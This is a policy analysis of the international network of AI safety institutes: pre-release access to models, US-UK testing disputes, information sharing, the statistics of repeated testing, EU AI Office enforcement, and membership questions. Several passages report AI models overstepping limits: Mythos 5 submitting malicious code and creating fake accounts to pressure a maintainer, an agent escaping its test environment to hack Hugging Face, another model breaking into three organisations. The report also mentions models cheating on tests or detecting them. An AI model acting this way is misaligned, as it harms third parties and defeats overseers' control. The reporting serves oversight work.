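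ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, came closer to getting access. Anthropic had invited it to join Glasswing, the programme through which chosen organisations used the Preview. On 2 June the company announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, as reported in MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and ENISA learned that it would not get the Preview. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

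The British institute's turn came with Mythos 5.1 in September:

| Model | Who could use it | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Roughly 200 organisations, including the US government | Tested it in April and a newer version in May |
| Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations, after a US government review | Tested it |
| Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations | Not allowed to test it before release |

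Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the restriction to American users doesn't explain the change, because Mythos 5 had the same restriction, but leaves the reason open.

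A broader explanation emerged two weeks later, when it became public that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for American reviews to come first. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". The British test of Mythos 5 fits that policy only if the American review came first, and the dates of the two tests aren't public.

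The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The reversal allowed the companies to share new models early but didn't require them to. Mythos 5.1 had been out for at least a month by then, so the British testers had lost more time on that model than the dispute over the request lasted.

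### One developer, one government

These agreements have only two parties because each side has something to offer the other. The developer gets expert testing and some goodwill from a government that might otherwise regulate it. The institute gets a model it has no legal power to demand. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, unpublished versions and internal security information. It also said that the researchers had tried to get round early safeguards, and that it had changed its defences as a result.

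A company has good reasons not to offer this to ten governments at once. Each additional team increases the risk that the model or its secrets could leak, and needs technical help in the weeks before a launch. Anthropic also asked its Glasswing partners to meet security requirements first, which a small institute might struggle to do.

Five developers now have agreements with the American centre. If all ten members of the Network wanted agreements with the same developers, they would need fifty in total, and each could have different terms. If each developer instead signed one agreement with the whole Network, only five would be needed, but nobody has the authority to sign for all ten members or to take responsibility for a leak.

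The British institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on what the US government, which is not a party to them, will tolerate. US influence grew during 2026. In June OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the Trump administration's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the companies' lists of partners for their most capable models would need government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

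The US government's request was hardly voluntary, since it had just made Anthropic switch off two models. Its power over the most important developers is the closest thing the AI Network has to a "shadow of hierarchy", the threat of government compulsion behind voluntary cooperation. So when the US and the UK want different things, the US can get its way without persuading the UK.

The American position is defensible. If a new model can find thousands of security holes, the country where it was built may reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people get access. A short delay for foreign testers would then affect only the order of testing. But testing before release is valuable mainly because the developer can still change the safeguards. An institute that has to wait for another government's review may get the model after launch, when it can still find problems but can't prevent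 them from reaching users.

### Verdicts that nobody can compare

Disagreements between institutes would be useful because they would show where a test was weak. They are rare in public, partly because institutes don't always publish their results. The American centre, for example, doesn't seem to have published any results on Mythos Preview to compare with the British ones, although the US government had the model.

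Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models before release and to show it only to selected companies that might take part. Other members of the network can't avoid repeating American tests if they don't know what the Americans test. There was also confusion within the US government in June, when some officials thought that an executive order had given a new group work that the American centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

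Chinese open-weight models avoid the problem of access. But the American and British tests of GLM-5.2 differed in scope, so neither is a repeat of the other. A proper repeat would be especially useful here because the American centre has a duty to represent its country's interests. A sceptical reader would have more reason to believe its findings on a Chinese model if an institute without the same interest had got the same result, though the duty doesn't make those findings wrong. The same goes for British or American tests of American models.

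### What institutes can tell each other

An institute that has tested a model can still help the members that haven't. How much it can pass on is the subject of Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Thurnherr asks two questions about each kind of information. Would a leak help somebody build more capable systems or cause harm? And does the information belong to a company? The answers produce three groups:

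| Share with the Network by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and for managing risk | Detailed test methods, including tasks | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software | Results after a model's release | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Early research findings | Model weights and other trade secrets |
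| Lessons about running an institute | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Most of what the Network has published falls in the first column. The other two contain the information that would prevent the most duplicated work. If the American centre learns in March that a model is dangerous and the model comes out in May, an institute that hears of the finding in June has by then either repeated the test or gone without one.

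Thurnherr is cautious mainly because companies may stop cooperating. If an institute passes on secrets, a developer with no legal duty to share can give it less next time. The other concern is leaks. A list of prompts that bring out a dangerous ability is also a set of instructions for misusing the model, and a hostile government may learn from even a bare result which line of research is promising. Thurnherr allows that some of the most sensitive information might still go directly to a trusted ally. In 2025 Britain and the United States were the obvious pair, but the events of September 2026 suggest that trust between them has weakened.

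The Canadian institute's 2026 paper generally favours openness about methods, while Thurnherr would consider detailed methods case by case. The two positions may differ little in practice, because an institute can explain how it ran and marked a test without revealing the tasks. The British report on Mythos Preview, for example, gives the number of attempts, the limit on the model's output and the number of steps completed, but not enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the simulated attack.

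Institutes can sometimes share security findings in the same form. In July 2026 the British institute discovered that models had acted against real people outside its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. The institute published an incident report and later an account of how it had improved its containment. This was embarrassing for the institute, but every other member could learn from it what to check before running similar tests.

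### What a second test is worth

If sharing is limited, some repetition is unavoidable, and it may also be desirable. Suppose a good test misses a model's dangerous ability 20% of the time. If two institutes test the model and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Usually the mistakes are related. If p is the chance that one test misses the danger, and ρ is the correlation between the two tests' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together), then

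P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both institutes miss the danger is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times the 0.04 it would be if their errors were uncorrelated.

More institutes don't necessarily help. A simple way to picture a correlation of 0.5 is that half the time all the testers share one method's luck, good or bad, and half the time their results are independent. The chance that all of them miss the danger is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ for n institutes:

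| Institutes | All miss, unrelated errors | All miss, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 10.0% |

Under these assumptions, the third institute adds little and the remaining seven add almost nothing. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real correlation between institutes. But the pattern holds for any weakness all the testers share, because repeating the tests cannot reveal it.

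The 2024 tests shared at least one weakness because the British and American institutes both had limited time with each model. They said real users would probably get more out of the new Sonnet than they had. If both tests understated its abilities for lack of time, their agreement on a low score would be weak evidence of its limits. The institutes also used similar software, which repeatedly had the model choose an action and then gave it the result. But most of the British hacking tasks were private and all the American ones were public, so the same bad task was less likely to mislead both institutes.

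When institutes use the same methods, two matching scores are weaker evidence that either is right. Thurnherr calls the extreme case of shared methods a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should therefore examine some results and methods. A sensible compromise would be for the institutes to agree on the question and on how to mark the answers, but for each to write its own tasks.

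Testers with little time also have to choose between repeating and dividing the work. Suppose two institutes have to look for two dangers. If each institute looks for one, it might miss that danger 20% of the time. If both look for both dangers, with half the effort on each, each test might miss 35% of the time. Both institutes would then miss a given danger about 12% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but about 24% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. So repeating the work catches more than dividing it only when the two tests are different enough.

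Testing by more institutes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each institute has a 5% chance of raising one about a harmless model, and any single alarm is enough to delay a release, then ten independent institutes will delay a harmless model about 40% of the time. Developers would have reason to object. Checking an alarm with a different test method would be fairer than relying on the most alarming result, but testers may not have time to do so before a launch.

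This makes the September episode look worse. If American agencies tested Mythos 5.1 and the British did not, only one government checked it before release instead of two. With the invented figures above, the chance of missing a danger would have risen from 12% to 20%, or from 4% to 20% if the two institutes' mistakes were unrelated.

### What repetition costs

No institute seems to publish what a single evaluation costs, but their budgets give a rough idea of who could afford to repeat one. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed C$50 million for the Canadian institute and €46.5 million to set up the European AI Office. Singapore's body received $37 million in set-up funding in 2022. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show what each could spend on testing in a year.

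Computing is part of the cost of testing a model. The British institute allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack, so ten attempts could use a billion tokens on one simulation. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so a test with a smaller limit would have understated its ability. An institute that can't afford the full test may do more harm than good by publishing a reassuring score from a smaller one.

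Expert staff may be scarcer than computing power. To test o1, the American institute borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Few other members of the network can call on similar expertise.

Testing also burdens developers, and Thurnherr argues that institutes can reduce this burden by aligning their methods, so that a company doesn't have to meet different expectations in each country. This advantage of common methods is a reason against variety.

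The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In the July 2026 incident, the British institute deliberately gave models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and the models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic then paused some outside tests of this kind, according to Ticong. If ten institutes had each run the same tests with the same containment, the expected number of runs with unauthorised actions would have been about 100.

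For the most hazardous abilities, then, two or three well-equipped institutes with different tasks would probably be better than ten with the same tasks. The other institutes could still add some independence by writing secret tasks for an institute with access to the model, which would run them and return the scores. The developer would have to agree to the scores being shared, and the other institutes would have to trust the one with access to report them honestly.

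## The European AI Office, a regulator inside the network

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body in the Network known to have legal power over developers. Its staff attend the same meetings and run the same joint tests as institutes that need a developer's permission to access its models. The British institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, but the Commission has been able to since 2 August 2026.

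The AI Office gets its powers from the EU AI Act, which applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include large-scale hacking, help with chemical or biological attacks, and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

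### From a question to a fine

The Office normally starts by talking to developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the "first tool of choice". If they don't settle the matter, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand documents and other information. A company that ignores the first request can get a second, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

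Under Article 92 the Office can also test the model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can lead to such a test. The panel needs only a simple majority to issue a warning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

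The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules on access. The Commission specifies what it needs and sets a deadline. It can ask for an ordinary online connection, the source code, the computers that host the model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and often a developer's most valuable secret. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the inspectors' work, so that the developer can't see which attacks they tried and block only those.

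The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in the past twelve months. The British institute has agreements with several developers, so the Commission might hesitate to appoint it if those agreements count as contracts.

If a test raises serious concerns, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings.

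The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with €50 million in sales could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its sales. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

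### The first four months

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the EU passed in 2026, didn't delay the powers over general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

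By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests had gone to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these companies prevent theft of their models, monitor use after release, and respond to outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators.

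Two incidents from the summer then became the main test of the law. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Anthropic's full answer could include the case in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during a test at the British institute. The Office, a member of the Network, would then be examining something that happened in another member's test.

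*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier had sounded tougher, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

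No public evidence shows that the Commission has forced a developer to open a model for testing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. ENISA is separate from the Commission, and Anthropic had been offering it access to Mythos models since before the powers began.

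The reach of the Office's powers is also uncertain. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Office's powers are weakest before a model's release, when a voluntary institute can do its most useful work. An institute with less legal power might then see a dangerous model before the regulator does.

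The Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández, of the news agency Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The British institute has about 200 people. The Office risks what Howlett and Ramesh call a second-order failure, a lack of capacity. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers raise a similar worry, noting that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them.

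### What a test has to prove

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to comply by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. Singapore's first score in the 2024 pilot lacked it, because the software marked some correct answers wrong.
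- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. A model that can attack a simulated network with no defenders may fail against a real company.
- Reproducibility means that other people can repeat the test under the same conditions and get consistent results.

The Network's voluntary guidance refers to this part of the Code in a footnote and gives practical advice on all three. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, code and settings so that others can repeat the test. To protect internal validity, they should check for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. They should also report signs that a model has detected the test, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

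The two documents differ mainly in what they are for:

| | Code of Practice | Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Developers of the most advanced models | Third-party evaluators |
| Purpose of the test | To assess a systemic risk | Any purpose the evaluator states |
| Consequence of ignoring it | The developer must show compliance with the Act in another way | None |
| Elicitation | At least as skilled as that of a realistic attacker | Suited to the purpose, with no minimum effort |
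| Agents and safeguards | Included where they affect the risk | Outside its scope |
| Interpretation | The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable | Outside its scope |

One test could satisfy both. For example, an evaluator might use a multiple-choice benchmark to find out whether a model knows how to make a virus more dangerous. If the evaluator elicits the model's best performance, uses fresh questions for the final score and keeps the logs, the developer could use the result in its risk assessment under the Code. The developer would still have to explain how this knowledge could lead to harm and whether the safeguards are good enough.

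Other tests fit only the Network's guidance or only the Code. A bank can follow the guidance to test how well a model answers multiple-choice questions about accounting, but the result has nothing to do with systemic risk. A test of whether an agent can break into a simulated company network matters a great deal under the Code, but the guidance doesn't cover agents.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has to enforce rules whose key terms depend partly on developers' own criteria. Two companies can choose different meanings of "safe" and different points at which to stop testing, and even a perfect test would not solve this problem. Martino Lena proposes classifying these choices publicly so that outsiders can see them, even if the companies remain free to make them. The Network could help by agreeing on common definitions.

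### One model, two examinations

In a hypothetical case, an American developer gives the British institute a new model in March under a voluntary agreement. In its safety policy, the developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Its own testers report that the model solves 46. The British team runs the same tasks with better tools and prompts, and the model solves 58. The team also finds a way around the model's existing safeguards and tells the developer in confidence. The developer fixes that weakness, decides to go by its own score, and releases the model in Europe in May without the extra safeguards.

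In June the AI Office asks the company for its test results. The request can cover the British report, because Article 91 applies to any document a developer holds, regardless of who wrote it, provided the Commission needs it to check compliance. The August requests already included a question about how companies respond to outsiders' recommendations. So the AI Office can obtain the British finding from the company even if the British institute never sends it.

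If the answers leave doubts, the Office can demand access and test the model itself. Suppose the model scores 53. This doesn't prove either earlier score wrong, because the company has changed the model since March. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the three is clearly above or below the limit. The company's lawyers would point this out. The Office would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's testers had used much weaker prompts than a real attacker would.

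Direct exchange between the two public bodies is more limited:

| Information | British institute to AI Office | AI Office to British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Published results, general methods, own software | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished scores and weaknesses | If the agreement allows it or the developer consents | Probably only if the developer consents |
| Source code, weights and other trade secrets | Only if the developer consents | Probably only if the developer consents |

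The agreement with the developer and the law on confidential information are the main limits on what the British institute can share. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but allows it to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if a suitable confidentiality arrangement exists. The British institute isn't a regulator, and developers trust it partly because it can't punish them. But this also means it may not qualify under Article 78 even if Britain signs such an arrangement, so the Commission may be unable to tell it very much.

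The developer's private discussion of a weakness with British scientists could become evidence that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway. More inspectors also increase the risk of a leak. If the Commission publicly announces an investigation, customers may leave long before anyone decides whether the developer broke the law.

The company could most easily protect itself next time by giving the British institute nothing, but it can't refuse the AI Office in the same way. The institute could therefore lose access because of how Europe used its result, while the Office would keep all its powers.

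### France beside the Commission

France has its own seat in the Network through INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The French government launched INESIA in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. Its tasks include supporting AI regulation. INESIA can test an American model, but it cannot fine the developer, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

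The AI Office and the French institute have fairly clear legal roles, but their scientific work overlaps, so both could spend months on the same model. They avoided this in the third joint test because the AI Office worked on hacking and the French institute on leaks and fraud, but no rule requires them to divide the work again.

France can also influence the Network's discussions in two ways, through its own seat and through its influence in Brussels as one of 27 EU countries. Germany, which has a new institute but no seat of its own, depends on the Commission to represent it. If the French institute and the Commission disagreed about a test, it would be unclear which represented European opinion.

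A case against Mistral, the Paris-based developer, would be more awkward. INESIA would be an obvious source of expert help, but it belongs to the French government, which has an interest in Mistral's success, and the rules on outside experts emphasise independence from developers. The Commission would have to do without good testers or risk being accused of bias. American officials would probably watch closely whether it treated Mistral as strictly as OpenAI.

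The AI Office shares supervision with national regulators. For the Act's transparency rules and banned practices, the Office supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products. If a French bank builds a chatbot on an American model, a French authority may examine the chatbot while the AI Office examines the model. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight EU countries had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact. The Office might not have known whom to contact in the other countries.

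### Frank talk in front of a regulator

Scientists learn a lot from one another's failures, but they may not want to discuss them with a regulator in the room. Suppose a Canadian tester mentions at a Network meeting that a certain model ignored its safeguards. The tester may only want advice on whether the test was faulty, but a colleague from the AI Office may take the remark as the first sign of a legal violation. The Network's founding texts contain no rules on what members may do with such information, so a cautious institute would keep quiet. The American centre, with its mission to resist foreign regulation, has an extra reason to do so.

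Institutes might also hesitate to lend the Office their secret tasks, because a set that took a year to write could lose much of its value if it leaked. If the Commission brings a case, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see much of the evidence under strict confidentiality. The rules protect authorities' internal documents, but the Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove a violation.

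So far there is no public evidence that the Office's presence has silenced anyone. The Office took an active part in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but it could not yet impose fines. The Network's last known meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, also took place before the Office had that power.

Supporters of the arrangement can argue that the Network needs a member with legal power. Evaluators can currently ignore the guidance without penalty. If the AI Office treated tests that follow it as stronger evidence, developers would have a reason to ask for such tests, and an evaluator who chose a weak prompt to please a client might lose business. If the Office asks companies about outside evaluators, they may also find it harder to shut out other institutes. Supporters can also argue that a score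 that may be challenged in court needs better documentation than one in a blog post.

But giving the Network's methods legal force would change how members negotiate them. A rule on retries that is harmless in voluntary guidance could cost an American company hundreds of millions of euros if the Commission relied on it. The American government would then have a reason to keep the guidance vague or leave the group, and the methods would lose some of the technical detail that made them useful to a regulator.

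The case for including a regulator is stronger when members discuss methods than when they share findings about particular models. Members can discuss how to grade an answer or detect cheating without exposing any company, and the later joint tests already replaced the models' names with letters. Before sharing findings about a named model, institutes could ask the developer to waive confidentiality, as companies sometimes do when competition authorities in several countries review the same merger.

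The Office could also promise not to use anything it hears in the Network as evidence, and to ask the developer formally instead. It would lose little, because it can already demand the information. But the promise would be hard to believe, because the unit has only 36 people. A scientist who hears about a weakness in a model may help draft questions to its developer the same day, and will know what to ask.

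## Membership, outsiders and competing forums

The Network faces Jessop's dilemma of openness and closure. Testers have to trust each extra person who joins their meetings, but a closed group goes without the help of outsiders. The Network has had the same ten members since November 2024. In that time, Germany has opened an institute, India and China have set up bodies of their own, and the United States has begun to discuss AI testing with China directly.

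It isn't clear what qualifies a country to join. Kenya is a member, although public documents contain very little about a Kenyan institute. Even lists of countries with an institute differ. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from a German industry association, names nine countries, including China but neither India nor Kenya. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) includes India and Kenya but not China.

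### Germany's new institute

Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement in May 2024 but had no institute when the Network began. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create one, and on 31 August the government announced that it would be in Berlin. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific body that will help the government judge the risks of advanced models and will have no regulatory powers. The institute will also examine laws for use in a crisis, a task most testing institutes don't have, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

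For now the institute is "virtual" and draws on two existing agencies. The cybersecurity agency, the BSI, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety.

The government hasn't settled how much the institute should cover. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about hacking, but later announcements added the opportunities of AI and sharing findings with businesses and civil society. Bitkom wants the institute to study only large threats, such as offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare. Pralle and colleagues also ask which models should be tested. A specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a pathogen, even if it isn't one of the general-purpose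 models that the AI Office supervises.

Most budget proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, several times what the American centre gets. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting the institute up as a state-owned limited company. With a suitable law, it could pay experts more than the civil service does and carry unspent money into the next year. In July the government said it couldn't yet give details of the legal form. The permanent site is also undecided, and the state of Saarland, which lost the first round to Berlin, intends to try again.

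The temporary arrangement matters most for the institute's work with developers. The Federal Network Agency has a central role in enforcing the EU AI Act in Germany, and it can ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. A developer that confidentially shows the institute a weakness may fear that the agency will pass it on. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share only general findings with the two agencies and leave out information about particular developers. The BSI has said that the institute won't do regulatory work.

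Wählisch worries about the opposite problem, that nobody has yet decided who can demand a remedy or when the European AI Office must become involved if the institute discovers a serious danger. A strict separation would reassure developers but could keep a warning from the only people able to act on it. The German government could reduce this conflict by naming in advance the few kinds of danger that the institute must report.

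### A third European seat

Pralle and colleagues infer from Germany's joint statements with Britain and France that the German institute is meant to join the international network. But the text that the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) adopted on 17 July doesn't mention the Network in its paragraph on AI safety. There, the two governments agree that their institutes will exchange knowledge and expertise and contribute to "European efforts". No public plan explains how a German seat would relate to the Commission's.

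One early argument for the Commission's seat was that it could speak for countries without institutes. *Safer together*, written by the non-profit The Future Society shortly before the Network's first meeting, calls the EU's inclusion a model for such regional representation. The argument no longer applies to Germany and never applied to France, which has its own seat.

Germany also has interests that the Commission can't fully represent. National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, while the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market as a whole. If a model were especially good at attacking software that German power companies use, the German government might consider the risk urgent even if the danger to the rest of Europe were small.

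The case against giving Germany a seat is mostly about precedent. With Germany, three of the eleven members would be the EU or EU countries. Italy, which also endorsed the Seoul Statement, could then ask for the same treatment, and so could any other EU country that set up an institute. Non-European members might object that Europe had several representatives in the drafting while they had one each. The founding texts don't include a voting rule, so nobody can answer this objection by giving the Europeans one shared vote.

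Germany doesn't lose much by waiting to join. The Network publishes its guidance, and its most sensitive information largely stays with the institute that produced it. By August the German institute was already in contact with its British and French counterparts and with the AI Office. German testers could also join an exercise as another member's guests, much as Australia brought in outside research groups for the second joint test. But Germany doesn't have an equal say in what the Network tests and writes next. The other members also have to work without German testers, and neither the second nor the third joint test included German.

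The members' decision on Germany should be an easy one. Germany is an ally of most members, endorsed the idea of the network in Seoul, and is likely to have more money for testing than some of them. If the members can't agree on a place for Germany, they are unlikely to agree on harder cases.

### India

India announced its institute in January 2025. The government planned to spread the work across universities and research organisations rather than build one central laboratory, and their early projects dealt with problems such as deepfakes and bias. It is unclear whether India has asked to join the Network or been invited.

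An Indian member would be useful to the Network, which has tested models in Telugu and Hindi, two of India's largest languages, without one. Indian testers could have said whether the tasks that Singapore's staff adapted for Hindi speakers made sense in India, and they could have helped check the AI judges.

Adding India would also help the members keep their promise to include countries in all regions. Kenya is the only member from Africa, and no member is from South Asia or Latin America.

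One objection to admitting India is that its priorities may differ from those of the largest institutes. Indian staff who work on deepfakes might want the Network to write guidance on them, and the Network, which has already postponed work on agents, can't take on every subject. This is a reason to agree on a programme before admitting new members, but a weak reason to exclude India. The French, Singaporean and British institutes also do different work, and the joint tests benefited from what each did best.

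India might decide that membership isn't worth the trouble. It can use the Network's guidance and the British and Singaporean software for free. It also hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where it had far more influence over the agenda than a new member would have in a technical network.

### For and against admitting China

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and research institutions launched in February 2025. It is an alliance of existing bodies, so it isn't obvious who would fill a Chinese seat or whether they could commit the Chinese government to anything. As with India, it is unclear whether China has sought a place or whether the members have offered one.

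One argument for admitting China is that its developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, which Network members already test. Chinese testers may know about faults that foreigners would take months to find, and they could check American findings about Chinese models. They would have their own interests, but only a subtle error would survive scrutiny from both sides. *Safer together* also points out that a failure in one region can have effects around the world. It recommends contact with non-Western bodies, including an AI centre that China runs with the BRICS group of emerging economies, but does not propose Chinese membership.

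The strongest argument against admitting China is secrecy. The members' private hacking tasks show what their governments worry about and how they look for it, and a list of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would be useful to any intelligence service. China might have the same fear about its own tests. Even if no secrets leaked, other members might say less in front of Chinese officials, just as they might in front of a European regulator.

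Keeping China out of the Network's ordinary meetings probably protects few secrets, though. Anyone there can download the Network's guidance, the reports on its joint tests and the software it recommends, and the members don't seem to share much unpublished information about particular models through the Network.

The political damage from admitting China would be greater. The American centre takes part in the Network partly to counter "authoritarian influence". If the other nine members admitted China against American wishes, the United States might well leave and withdraw the drafts on which the Network's guidance depends. For now, China's membership would not be worth that loss. The members could still compare methods with Chinese scientists at open workshops, which don't require Network membership or the sharing of secret tasks.

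### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

While China remained outside the Network, the American government dealt with it directly on AI. In September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during talks on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

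The two governments described the agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and described the channel as one for "AI incidents". This difference may be harmless, since officials on both sides know what they mean, though a disagreement over the word "incident" would do more damage.

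*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such testing is very close to the Network's subject. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

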